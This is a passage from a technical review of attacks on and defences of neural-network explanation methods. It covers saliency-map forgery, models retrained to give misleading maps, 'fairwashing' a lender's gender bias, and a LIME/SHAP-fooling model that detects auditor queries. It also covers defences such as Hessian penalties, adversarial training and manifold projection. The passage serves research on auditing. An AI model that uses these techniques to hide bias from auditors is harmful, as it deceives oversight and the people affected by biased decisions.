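Explanation-preserving attacks are a harder problem, because a robust map helps the attacker. A malware author who gets a file labelled harmless also wants its map to stay the same, and all twelve definitions favor an unchanged map. A defender could instead require the map to change noticeably whenever the predicted class changes. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that this rule would help an adversary who wants to change both the prediction and the map and does not care what the new map looks like. They leave open how far the requirements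 for different adversaries conflict.

### The same map for every input

A method that returns the same map for every input satisfies all twelve definitions. For example, a program that always highlights the centre of the photograph passes any test of stability, because no perturbation can move the highlighted region. But its output gives no information about the network, since it would be the same for any network.

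The definitions cannot rule this program out because they compare maps only with each other, not with the model. Banning constant maps would not help, because some constant maps are faithful. The gradient of the lender's linear model is (2, −1.5, 0.5) for every applicant, and it describes that model exactly. Robustness and faithfulness are therefore separate requirements, and each needs its own test.

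The objection is especially important for defences that retrain the network, because training can change the maps themselves. If a defence penalises only the difference between the maps of an image and its perturbed copy, the network can reduce this penalty to zero by having one map for all images. Hahnemann and colleagues criticise earlier work on adversarial training for measuring only how much an attack changes the maps of the defended network. They add two measurements that refer back to the original network:

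- **Fidelity** is the average distance between the original network's map and the defended network's map of the same unmodified image. Despite its name, it is a distance, so a low value is good.
- **Deviation** is the average distance between the original network's map of the unmodified image and the defended network's map of the attacked image.

A network that gives the same map for every input would do badly on both. However, fidelity measures how closely the new maps resemble the old ones, not whether they are correct. Retraining can make a network rely on different features, in which case an accurate map should differ from the old one.

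### Training a flatter network

Beta-smoothing changes only the copy of the network that computes the explanation. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* changes the network itself, so the explanation describes the same model that makes the predictions. Its three methods are all meant to reduce the size of the Hessian, which limits how much the gradient can change.

**Weight decay** shrinks every weight a little at each training step:

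$$w\ \leftarrow\ w-\alpha\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal L_0}{\partial w}+\lambda w\right)$$

Here $\mathcal L_0$ is the ordinary training loss, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the decay strength. Smaller weights lower the upper bound on the Hessian. Many developers already use weight decay because it can improve accuracy on new data.

**Softplus activations** replace the ReLU from the start of training. A smaller $\beta$ lowers the bound further if the weights do not grow to compensate.

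**A Hessian penalty** adds the quantity of interest directly to the loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_0+\zeta\sum_x\|H(x)\|^2$$

The difficulty is the cost. Computing the full Hessian takes one backward pass through the network for every input value, which means 3,072 passes for a single CIFAR-10 image. The Berlin group therefore estimates the norm with a random vector $v$, whose entries are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1. For such a vector, $\mathbb E[v_jv_k]$ is 1 if $j=k$ and 0 otherwise, so

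$$\mathbb E\,\|Hv\|^2=\sum_{i,j,k}H_{ij}H_{ik}\,\mathbb E[v_jv_k]=\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}^2=\|H\|^2$$

Two backward passes compute $Hv$ without forming the full Hessian. The first gives the gradient, whose product with $v$ is a single number, and the second differentiates that number. A single estimate can be far off. If $H$ has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the true value is 10, but $v=(0.5,-1.2)$ gives 3.7 and $v=(1.5,0.3)$ gives 20.3. Averaging the estimates over many images tends to cancel the errors. The penalty works only for softplus networks, because the second derivative of the ReLU is zero away from its kink.

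Wang and colleagues propose a related penalty on only the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which limits curvature in the direction where it is greatest but not in the others. ExpO, another method in Noppel and Wressnegger's survey, uses penalties that don't involve the Hessian. One version penalises a network when a linear model fits it poorly near an input, and another penalises differences between the explanation maps of neighbouring inputs.

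### Results with random noise

The Berlin group also tested these remedies in its noise experiment on CIFAR-10. The table shows some of the results for noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range. The last column gives the correlation between the gradient maps before and after adding the noise.

| Weight decay $\lambda$ | Activation | Hessian penalty $\zeta$ | Accuracy | Correlation of maps |
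|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ReLU | 0 | 85.8% | 0.32 |
| 0.0005 | ReLU | 0 | 88.6% | 0.45 |
| 0.005 | ReLU | 0 | 86.1% | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | ReLU | 0 | 81.4% | 0.64 |
| 0.0005 | softplus, $\beta=10$ | 0 | 88.8% | 0.49 |
| 0.0005 | softplus, $\beta=1$ | 0 | 86.8% | 0.63 |
| 0 | softplus, $\beta=10$ | 0.000001 | 85.7% | 0.73 |
| 0 | softplus, $\beta=10$ | 0.001 | 82.4% | 0.94 |

Moderate weight decay improved both accuracy and stability. The Hessian penalty had the largest effect relative to the loss in accuracy. At $\zeta=0.000001$, it more than doubled the correlation compared with the undefended network and left accuracy practically unchanged.

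*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* also tested a network with all three remedies ($\lambda=0.0005$, $\beta=10$, $\zeta=0.000001$) on other explanation methods. Compared with the undefended network, the correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients, from 0.78 to 0.94 for guided backpropagation and from 0.91 to 0.98 for LRP. For the gradient, it reached 0.73, no higher than with the same Hessian penalty and no weight decay. Adding weight decay mainly helped accuracy, which never exceeded 86.5% without it.

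Training for a correlation near 1 can weaken the classifier. If the Hessian were zero everywhere, the class score would be a linear function and its gradient would be the same for every image. The correlation would be perfect and the map accurate, but the classifier would be much weaker. The results show a move in this direction. Without weight decay, raising $\zeta$ to 0.01 left the correlation at 0.94 and reduced the accuracy to 80.1%.

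The paper calls its noisy images "adversarially perturbed", but it did not search for a harmful perturbation. The noise has a length of about 1.4, close to the 1.7 of an attack that changes every value by 8/255, but typically only about 1/55 of the noise's length lies along the direction an attacker would choose. The experiments therefore show that the remedies make maps steadier, but not how well the maps withstand a deliberate attack.

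### Gaps between the scores

*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* argues that a small Hessian is the wrong goal on its own, because the ranking of the top features also depends on the gaps between their scores. Let $\Delta_{ij}(x)=h_i(x)-h_j(x)$ be the lead of feature $i$ over feature $j$. The paper defines the "thickness" $\Theta_{ij}$ as the average lead along straight lines from $x$ to perturbed inputs, and gives the lower bound

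$$\Theta_{ij}\ \ge\ \Delta_{ij}(x)-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\|H_i(x)-H_j(x)\|$$

where $H_i$ is the row of the Hessian that describes how the score of feature $i$ changes. Suppose the two rows differ by a vector of length 1 and the perturbation has a length of at most 0.3. A lead of 0.2 then gives a thickness of at least 0.05. With a lead of 0.1, the bound is −0.05, which guarantees nothing, although the Hessian is the same.

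A positive thickness does not prove that two features keep their order, because thickness is an average. If one feature's lead over the other shrinks steadily from 0.2 to −0.1, the average is still positive, at 0.05, but the features have swapped places by the end.

The paper's training method, R2ET, rewards a large gap between the top features and the others, and penalises the Hessian. The researchers tested it with an attack designed to displace the top features. The table shows the percentage of top features that stayed at the top, counting the top 8 for the tabular datasets (Adult and Bank) and the top 50 for the image datasets.

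| Training | Adult | Bank | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.6 | 83.0 | 59.0 | 66.5 |
| Estimated Hessian penalty only | 87.1 | 78.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 |
| Gaps only | 97.5 | 100.0 | 82.8 | 67.3 |
| Gaps and Hessian penalty | 92.1 | 80.4 | 85.7 | 75.0 |

The results on tabular data support the paper's argument. The Hessian penalty made the rankings slightly less stable than no defence at all, while wider gaps made them considerably more stable. But on the image datasets, the Hessian penalty alone did nearly as well as the best version of R2ET. Wider gaps alone could do the same on CIFAR-10, where a variant of R2ET that compares fewer pairs of features scored 77.7 without the Hessian penalty and 78.0 with it.

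The choice of attack also affected the results, so a defence can look strong merely because it was tested against a weaker attack. On a graph dataset called ADHD, an attack that maximised the mean squared error between the maps left 81% of the undefended network's top features in place, whereas the attack on the ranking left only 46%.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes the network to attacks while it learns. In each training step, the developer attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the damage:

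$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Ordinary adversarial training methods such as PGD-AT, TRADES and MART protect only predictions and do not use explanation maps. PGD-AT trains the network to give attacked images their correct label $y$. TRADES trains on unmodified images and penalises any difference between the network's outputs for an image and its attacked version. MART gives this penalty more weight when the network assigns the correct class a low probability.

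Several other methods do. **Robust attribution regularization** (RAR), which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2019, adds a term based on Integrated Gradients:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{RAR}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(f(\tilde x),y\big)+\lambda\,\|\mathrm{IG}(x,\tilde x)\|_1$$

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The term IG divides the change in the loss between $x$ and $\tilde x$ among the features and adds up the absolute values of their contributions, so that positive and negative contributions don't cancel. To apply RAR to other explanation methods, Hahnemann and colleagues replace this term with the distance $d(h(x),h(\tilde x))$ between the two maps, which a constant map would reduce to zero.

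**ATEX** and **CRC** try to save computation by skipping a full attack, which would search for the worst perturbation. ATEX perturbs images at right angles to the gradient, which barely changes the prediction but may change the explanation map. CRC adds uniform random noise and penalises changes in the map's direction and length.

Hahnemann and colleagues extend the three ordinary methods to explanations and mark the new versions with an X. The simplest version, X-PGD-AT, has the loss

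$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),y\big)+\lambda\,d\big(h_\theta(\tilde x),\,h_{\theta'}(x)\big)$$

where $\theta'$ stands for the weights of the original network. The map of the attacked image must stay close to the original network's map of the unmodified image, so a constant map no longer solves the problem.

### The Karlsruhe comparison

Hahnemann and colleagues tested all these methods on Grad-CAM maps. They trained three ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10, applied each defence to all three and attacked the defended networks. The attacker knew the weights, could change each colour value by up to 8/255 and took 500 steps. They retuned the attack's settings for each defended network, so a defence could not succeed just because the settings were unsuitable.

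They also had to make sure the attack was strong enough. When they maximised the prediction error in a dual attack, the prediction term of the loss outweighed the map term, and only 23% of the maps came close to the target. When they aimed for the most probable wrong class instead, 99% did.

The target map was a square, which looks nothing like a normal explanation. Seven annotators judged whether sample maps were close to the target, and they agreed fairly well (Fleiss's kappa of 0.73, where 1 means perfect agreement). The researchers took the majority verdict for each map and set the threshold for a successful forgery at the distance that best separated the close maps from the rest, a mean squared error of 0.084. The **fooling rate** is the share of attacked images whose maps are closer to the target than this threshold.

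The table shows the results for the targeted prediction-preserving attack. RAR and the X methods used the same kind of attack during training. The last column gives the computing time for one pass through the training data.

| Defence | Accuracy on unmodified images | Fooling rate | Fidelity (low is good) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 99.8% | 0 | – |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 0.3% | 0.044 | 91 s |
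| TRADES | 79.8% | 0.3% | 0.036 | 96 s |
| MART | 74.6% | 0.1% | 0.047 | 95 s |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 30.8% | 0.050 | 757 s |
| CRC | 77.2% | 38.4% | 0.108 | 120 s |
| RAR | 87.1% | 98.3% | 0.093 | 612 s |
| X-PGD-AT | 71.0% | 99.9% | 0.099 | 607 s |
| X-TRADES | 88.1% | 0.2% | 0.045 | 589 s |
| X-MART | 83.5% | 69.2% | 0.095 | 606 s |

Ordinary adversarial training reduced the fooling rate to practically zero, although it takes no account of explanations. ATEX and CRC, which are designed to protect explanations, still let about a third of the forgeries through. They did stop well over half, though Hahnemann and colleagues call both ineffective against this attack. The comparison also puts ATEX and CRC at a disadvantage, because neither was developed for Grad-CAM and the researchers took their settings from an earlier publication, while searching for the best settings for RAR and the X methods.

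Ordinary adversarial training reduced the networks' accuracy on unmodified images by 12 to 17 percentage points and changed their explanation maps. The paper calls these changes minimal, but the structural similarity between the old and new maps was only 0.50 to 0.58, and the correlation was 0.71 to 0.78. The low fooling rate therefore does not come from producing the same map for every image, but users of a defended network see noticeably different explanations.

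Surprisingly, RAR, X-PGD-AT and X-MART failed against prediction-preserving attacks when they trained on that same kind of attack, with fooling rates between 33% and almost 100%. When they trained on attacks that change the prediction, their fooling rates in the same test were at most 1.6%. Learning to resist changes in the prediction thus seems to protect the explanation map as well. Hahnemann and colleagues report that their search found no satisfactory settings for training these methods on prediction-preserving attacks, so poor tuning may also have contributed to the failures.

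X-TRADES is the exception, since its networks were as hard to fool as those from ordinary adversarial training and kept an accuracy of 88.1%, eight percentage points above TRADES. This weakens the paper's conclusion that explanation-aware training has little or no benefit, at least for a user who is worried only about prediction-preserving attacks. Against dual attacks, the X-TRADES networks classified 3% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 31% to 38% for the ordinary methods.

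Under explanation-preserving attacks, the networks with ordinary adversarial training also classified only 31% to 38% of the images correctly, while their maps hardly changed. An attacker who wants a wrong prediction behind a normal-looking map therefore still succeeds on many images, as Noppel and Wressnegger's analysis predicts for robust maps.

The defender does not need to guess the attacker's target map. The researchers used RAR and the X methods to train networks against dual attacks that highlight one half of the image, then attacked those networks with the opposite half as the target. The fooling rate never exceeded 1%.

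Explanation-aware training took about six times as long as ordinary adversarial training. Attacks on the explanation map need around 200 steps to take full effect, while the ordinary methods trained with 7, and each step must also differentiate the explanation. ATEX took the longest overall. Each of its 200 passes through the data took 757 seconds, so training one network would take about 42 hours, compared with about 16 minutes for ten passes of ordinary adversarial training.

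It is unclear how far these results extend. Hahnemann and colleagues tested one explanation method and one small architecture on images of 32 by 32 pixels. They expect similar results for larger images and networks, but the experiments already took about 16,000 GPU hours. In *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, adversarial training made gradient maps less robust on CIFAR-10, leaving 61.6% of the top features in place, compared with 66.5% without any defence. That version trained against a single-step attack on the ranking, so it may have failed because the attack was weak rather than because the maps were gradients.

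Why ordinary adversarial training protects Grad-CAM maps is also unknown. The Karlsruhe researchers did not measure the curvature of their networks, so their study does not test the Berlin group's account. Like the other training remedies, adversarial training helps only if whoever controls the model wants its explanations to be robust.

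## Models that predict the same and explain differently

A provider who wants misleading explanations can train a network to produce them. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, took three finished ImageNet classifiers and continued their training with an additional goal:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_C+\lambda\,\mathcal L_F$$

Here $\mathcal L_C$ is the ordinary classification loss, $\mathcal L_F$ measures how far the explanation maps are from the maps the provider wants, and $\lambda$ balances the two. This training also affects the maps for images the provider has never seen, including those an auditor picks later.

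### Retraining for a misleading map

Heo and colleagues tried four goals:

- **Location:** every map highlights the same uninformative region, such as the frame of the picture.
- **Top-k:** the pixels that had the highest scores in the original network lose them.
- **Centre of mass:** the map's centre of mass moves as far as possible from its original position.
- **Swap:** in pictures that contain both an elephant and a fire truck, the explanation for "African elephant" highlights the fire truck, and vice versa.

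The table shows how often each manipulation succeeded on the explanation method used in training. Each goal has its own success threshold, so the rates can't be compared across goals. The swap has two rates because it has to work for both classes.

| Goal | Method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | LRP | 87.5% | 83.2% | 26.6% |
| Location | Grad-CAM | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
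| Top-k | LRP | 96.3% | 61.5% | 53.8% |
| Top-k | Grad-CAM | 96.0% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Centre of mass | LRP | 99.9% | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Centre of mass | Grad-CAM | 81.0% | 67.3% | 72.7% |
| Swap | LRP | 94.5% / 95.0% | 34.0% / 31.5% | 0% / 0% |
| Swap | Grad-CAM | 1.0% / 70.0% | 76.0% / 87.5% | 4.0% / 0% |

Making a map uninformative was therefore much easier than making it highlight a particular wrong object. Classification accuracy fell only slightly, by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points across the 24 manipulated networks, with an average of 1.6.

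A drop this small doesn't prove that the maps are wrong, because retraining could have changed what the network relies on, in which case the new maps would be correct. Heo and colleagues checked this for one DenseNet121 with the top-k goal. They altered pixels in the order of importance given by each map and recorded how much each network's score fell. With the original network's map, both networks' scores fell almost equally. With the manipulated network's map, both scores fell less than when pixels were altered in random order. The manipulated network therefore still relied on the same parts of the picture as the original, although its map highlighted other parts.

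They also looked for ways to detect or prevent the manipulation:

- Adding noise to the weights did not expose it, because the original and the manipulated network lost accuracy at a similar rate.
- Adversarial training did not prevent it. They forged the Grad-CAM maps of an adversarially trained ResNet50 and kept its resistance to attacks on the prediction.
- SmoothGrad was harder to fool. On VGG19, the forged maps looked convincing only after the network had lost around 10% of its top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the five most probable.
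- Comparing several explanation methods helps in some cases. The VGG19 network trained to mislead LRP with the location goal also misled the gradient method on 67% of the images, but Grad-CAM on fewer than 1%.

Some developers add a term like $\mathcal L_F$ to stop the network from relying on the background. They mark the relevant part of each training image and penalise maps that highlight anything else. Noppel points out that this closely resembles a manipulation. The network may learn to produce the desired map without learning to use the desired features.

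### Why the data leave the map free

Heo and colleagues explained their success with a sketch in which two decision boundaries classify the same data almost equally well but have very different gradients. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, turned this idea into a theorem. Their argument has four steps:

1. Realistic data fill only a few of the input dimensions. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, but most combinations of values look like noise. The realistic ones lie on or near a thin, curved surface, the data manifold. Let $d$ be its dimension and $D$ the number of input features.
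2. Training and testing use only realistic data. They determine the model's output on the manifold, and therefore also how the output changes along it. They do not determine how the output changes when an input leaves the manifold.
3. The gradient at each point has $d$ components along the manifold and $D-d$ components perpendicular to it. If $d$ is much smaller than $D$, most of the components are perpendicular.
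4. A provider can therefore set most of the gradient freely without changing a single prediction on realistic data.

The argument does not involve curvature, so it applies even to a linear model, whose gradient never turns.

### The theorem

Let $g$ be the original model, $S$ the data manifold and $h^t$ any target map. Anders and colleagues prove that there is another model $\tilde g$ with

$$\tilde g(x)=g(x)\quad\text{and}\quad\mathrm{MSE}\big(h_{\tilde g}(x),\,h^t(x)\big)\le\frac dD\qquad\text{for all }x\in S$$

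Both models have the same training, validation and test error. The theorem assumes that the gradient of $g$ is bounded. It also scales the entries of all maps to between −0.5 and 0.5, which does not affect the relative importance of the features.

To construct $\tilde g$, describe each input near the manifold by its position $u$ along it and its displacements $v_1,\dots,v_{D-d}$ away from it, and define

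$$\tilde g(u,v)=g(u)+\sum_j v_j\,h^t_j(u)$$

On the manifold, every $v_j$ is zero, so the added sum is zero and the output does not change. The derivative with respect to $v_j$ is $h_j^t$, which matches the target. A curved manifold may need many overlapping patches of such coordinates, and most of the proof is about joining them smoothly. The $D-d$ perpendicular components then contribute no error. Each of the $d$ remaining components contributes a squared error of at most 1, and dividing the total by $D$ gives the bound.

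For Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, Anders and colleagues estimate about 30 dimensions for 784 pixels, which gives a bound of 0.038. Even a blank map would satisfy this bound for a target that is 0.5 on a tenth of the pixels and zero elsewhere, because the mean square of that target is 0.025. The construction is more powerful than the bound implies, because the provider can also multiply the perpendicular components by a large number. Only relative importance counts, so the components that the provider cannot change become negligible.

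The proof covers the gradient, gradient × input and one version of LRP. It shows that a suitable function exists, but not that a network of a given size can represent it or that training will find it.

### Testing the manifold assumption

The theorem requires the data to lie exactly on a low-dimensional manifold. Real measurements contain noise, so they fill a thin layer around it. If an input is a distance $t$ from the manifold and the provider has added a slope $c$ in that direction, the output changes by about $ct$. The provider therefore can't make the forged components arbitrarily large without changing some predictions.

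In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured how much of an unmanipulated network's gradient lies along the manifold. They trained autoencoders on six image datasets and used them to generate or reconstruct the images, so that they could calculate the directions along the manifold. They divided the length of the gradient's component along the manifold by the length of the whole gradient. For a random vector, this fraction is about $\sqrt{d/D}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the manifold and $D$ is the number of pixels. This gives 0.1 for digits of 32 by 32 pixels on a ten-dimensional manifold.

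The average fraction of the gradient along the manifold was well above the random value on all six datasets. Training on realistic data therefore influences the gradient's direction, and Anders and colleagues overstate the case in calling its perpendicular components essentially random. But on every dataset, the fraction was smaller for the gradient than for Integrated Gradients, gradient × input and SmoothGrad. Enlarging the digits to 256 by 256 pixels, which adds dimensions without adding variety, reduced the fraction for all four methods.

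These results describe networks whose developers were not trying to influence the map. They do not limit how much a provider could change it on purpose, since the theorem requires only the freedom to change the perpendicular components. The study also cannot show whether real photographs lie on a manifold, because its pictures were generated by an autoencoder, which places them on one by design.

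### A loophole in the softmax

Providers can forge some maps without any assumption about the data. A classifier usually converts its scores $f_1,\dots,f_K$ into probabilities with the softmax function. Adding the same function $q(x)$ to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+q(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)+q(x)}}=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

The gradient of the score, however, changes by $\nabla q$, which the provider can choose. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points this out. Suppose the lender from the first section gives "approve" its usual score and "reject" a score of 0. If the lender adds 100 times each applicant's years at their current address to both scores, the probabilities of approval stay the same, but the gradient of the "approve" score changes from (2, −1.5, 0.5) to (2, −1.5, 100.5).

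This manipulation preserves the model's probabilities for every possible input, so no test of those probabilities can reveal it. According to Anders and colleagues, maps are conventionally computed from the pre-softmax scores. A simple remedy is to compute them from the probabilities instead. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses the manipulation to alter Grad-CAM maps that should locate a soccer ball, and finds that maps computed from the probabilities stay the same.

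### A lender that hides its use of gender

Anders and colleagues illustrate their argument with a bank that uses gender and income to decide on loans. They used synthetic applicants because the licences of two real credit datasets did not allow them to publish results. Gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income ranges from 0 to 1. The model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. If the bank approves every applicant who scores above zero, it accepts all men and rejects all women.

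The gradient map is (0.9, 0.1), so an auditor would notice the discrimination immediately. To hide it, the bank adds the applicant's taxes as a third feature. Taxes are always 0.4 times income, so for every applicant

$$0\cdot x_{\text{gender}}+0.4\,x_{\text{income}}-1\cdot x_{\text{taxes}}=0$$

The bank can add any multiple of this expression to the score without changing a decision. It adds 1,000 times the expression:

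| | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Added weights | 0 | 400 | −1000 |
| Manipulated weights | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1000 |

A man with an income of 0.5 pays taxes of 0.2. His original score is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, and his new score is 0.9 + 200.05 − 200 = 0.95. Gender still determines the outcome of every application, but it now makes up only 0.06% of the map's total weight.

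The new map correctly describes the new model. Raising income by 0.01 without raising taxes would increase the score by 4. However, no applicant has a higher income without also having higher taxes, so the map describes how the model responds to inputs that don't occur in practice.

The manipulation also has weaknesses. The bank controls only one direction, (0, 0.4, −1), so it cannot produce a map in which income alone matters. With gradient × input, the man's contributions are 0.9 for gender, 200.05 for income and −200 for taxes. An auditor who knows that taxes depend on income can add those two contributions, get 0.05 and see that gender dominates. The multiplier of 1000 also makes the model sensitive to errors in the data. If a woman with an income of 0.5 reports taxes that are 0.001 too low, her score rises from −0.85 to 0.15 and the bank approves her loan. A multiplier of 100 would reduce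 this risk and still keep gender below 1% of the gradient map.

### Forged maps for image networks

An image network has no exact equation between its features that the provider can write down. Anders and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a copy $\tilde g$ of the original network with a loss much like that of the Berlin input attack, except that the search adjusts the weights instead of the pixels:

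$$\mathcal L=\sum_i\|g(x_i)-\tilde g(x_i)\|^2+\gamma\sum_i\|h_{\tilde g}(x_i)-h^t\|^2$$

The target was a picture of the number 42. They used VGG16 for CIFAR-10 and a small network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They forged maps for the gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and LRP.

The forged maps had a structural similarity to the target of about 0.8 on both training and test images. Anders and colleagues report that accuracy changed by about 0.2 percentage points. This fits their detailed results for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy fell by at most 0.24 points, but not for CIFAR-10, where it fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points.

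Compared with Heo and colleagues, they had more control over the map and kept the probabilities of all classes close to the original ones. Noppel considers accuracy the more reasonable constraint in most scenarios. Agreement with the original model matters when the adversary replaces a model already in use, because users could notice changed decisions.

The experiments cover less than the theorem does, because every image had the same target map, which showed the number 42. An auditor who saw that map twice would become suspicious, so a provider who wants to deceive her needs a different, plausible map for each image. The theorem allows this, and the loss could include several targets, but the experiments did not test it.

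### Projecting the map onto the data manifold

The argument also suggests a defence. If two models agree everywhere on the manifold, they also agree on how the output changes along it. Anders and colleagues therefore keep only the part of the gradient that lies along the manifold:

$$\hat h(x)=P\,\nabla g(x)$$

The matrix $P$ projects onto the tangent space, the flat space that touches the manifold at $x$. In the loan example, the data lie on a plane with the normal vector $n=(0,\,0.4,\,-1)$. To project the original weights $w=(0.9,\,0.1,\,0)$, one subtracts their component along $n$:

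$$w-\frac{w\cdot n}{n\cdot n}\,n=(0.9,\,0.1,\,0)-\frac{0.04}{1.16}\,(0,\,0.4,\,-1)\approx(0.9,\,0.086,\,0.034)$$

The manipulated weights differ from the original ones only by a multiple of $n$. The projection removes this multiple, so both sets of weights give the same map, in which gender again dominates.

The projected map does not show which features the model uses internally, since it gives taxes some credit even though the original model ignored them. How it divides credit between income and taxes also depends on the units. If the bank recorded taxes in units that made them equal to income, the projected map would be (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). An auditor can rely on the score for gender in this example, but not on how the map divides credit between two features that always change together.

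For images, the tangent space is unknown, and Anders and colleagues estimate it in two ways:

- For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they find the training images most similar to $x$ and fit a flat space of 30 dimensions through them.
- On CIFAR-10, even the most similar images differ too much for this to work. They train an autoencoder for each class and calculate how the reconstructed image responds to small changes in its compressed code. The directions with the strongest responses span the estimated tangent space. This took about 48 hours on four GPUs, and they expect ImageNet to be difficult as well as expensive.

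After projection, the maps of the original and manipulated networks looked very similar and were less noisy than the unprojected maps. Anders and colleagues then trained networks to forge the projected maps directly. On Fashion-MNIST, these forgeries were considerably less similar to the target than forgeries of unprojected maps, even when the researchers more than doubled the weight of the map term in the loss.

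If the tangent space is known exactly, an attacker can change the projected map only by changing the model's outputs on real data, but if it is estimated, the attacker can also exploit errors in the estimate. The auditor's knowledge of the data therefore limits how well the defence works, and the tests on small images do not show how well it would work on larger ones.

### LIME and SHAP query inputs that do not exist

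Black-box explanation methods don't compute gradients, but they also depend on how the model behaves away from real data. On tabular data, LIME adds random noise to each feature separately, so an applicant with income 0.5 and taxes 0.2 may become one with income 0.9 and taxes −0.6. A bank could recognise this query by checking whether taxes equal 0.4 times income.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a model that takes advantage of this. It consists of a biased rule $f$, a harmless rule $\psi$ and a detector that guesses whether an input is real:

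$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x)&\text{if }x\text{ looks real}\\ \psi(x)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Real people get biased decisions, but most of the outputs the explanation method analyzes come from the harmless rule. To build the detector, Slack and colleagues perturbed real cases as LIME or SHAP does, then trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to distinguish the real cases from the perturbed ones.

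They tested the attack on three datasets: COMPAS (criminal histories of defendants in Florida), Communities and Crime (places in the United States), and German Credit (loan applicants). The biased rule used only race or gender. The harmless rule used a single feature. For the first two datasets, this was an invented feature unrelated to race, and for German Credit, it was the loan rate as a share of income. An attack succeeded if it moved importance away from the sensitive feature. The last column shows how often the model built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the biased rule on new cases.

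| Dataset | Cases | Sensitive feature | Success against LIME | Success against SHAP | Agreement (SHAP attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 | race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The model used in the attack against LIME agreed with the biased rule on every new case in all three datasets, so the attack did not change the provider's decisions on those cases. In one COMPAS example, the LIME score for race changed from −0.42 to 0, and the invented feature received a score of 0.42.

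The attack was less convincing against SHAP. SHAP's queries are harder to recognise, probably because they keep some of the person's real values and take the others from typical cases. The model's 75% agreement with the biased rule means that the detector mistook about half of the real communities for queries, if the harmless rule agrees with the biased one half of the time by chance. The model applied the harmless rule to those communities, so it hid the bias partly by being less biased. When the harmless rule combined two invented features, success against SHAP fell to 67% on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the fixed sum of the SHAP scores, which spreads credit over several features when no single one stands out.

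The detector needs to be fairly good but does not have to be perfect. On COMPAS, LIME was very vulnerable once the detector's F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, exceeded 0.8. SHAP's explanations started to change at about 0.45, but hiding race completely required a very accurate detector.

The provider also has to guess which method the auditor will use. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Changing a method's settings protected the auditor much less. The attack on LIME worked equally well when Slack and colleagues changed how LIME weights its queries by distance, and the attack on SHAP still worked when they changed the number of typical cases from 10 to 5 or 15.

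### Defences for black-box methods

Most defences make the queries more realistic, so that a detector has less to go on. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, review three of them:

- **Neighborhood SHAP** takes replacement values from people similar to the person in question. It reduces the effect of the attack, but Carmichael and Scheirer consider it unclear whether its explanations are as good as SHAP's and keep the same mathematical properties.
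- **CLIME** restricts LIME's queries with rules, such as a fixed relation between income and taxes. An expert has to write these rules, and the data must be discrete.
- **EMaP** chooses its perturbations so that they preserve the shape of the data manifold better.

Baniecki and Biecek's survey lists other methods, including knockoff imputation, which fills in missing values with artificial ones that preserve the correlations in the data. *SHLIME* (2025) is a more recent attempt to stop the attack by Slack and colleagues.

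Carmichael and Scheirer leave the queries unchanged and look for suspicious answers. The auditor collects real cases and the model's decisions on them. For each query, she finds the most similar real cases and checks whether the model made the same decision on them. If the model rejects nearly all women but approves a query that closely resembles several rejected women, the answer counts as abnormal. If abnormal answers are much more common among the queries than among real cases, the model is probably treating the two differently. A second algorithm applies the same test to individual queries to correct the explanation. On real datasets, this approach detected the attack and restored the hidden features to LIME and SHAP explanations.

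The approach needs only the model's decisions, but it depends on real cases that the provider has not used for training. It also assumes that an honest model treats queries much like similar real cases, which becomes less certain the further a query is from the data.

Noppel and his co-authors developed POMELO, a version of LIME that generates complete new inputs with a neural network instead of switching off parts of an image. Its queries are measurably closer to real data than LIME's.

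### Manipulating the probabilities

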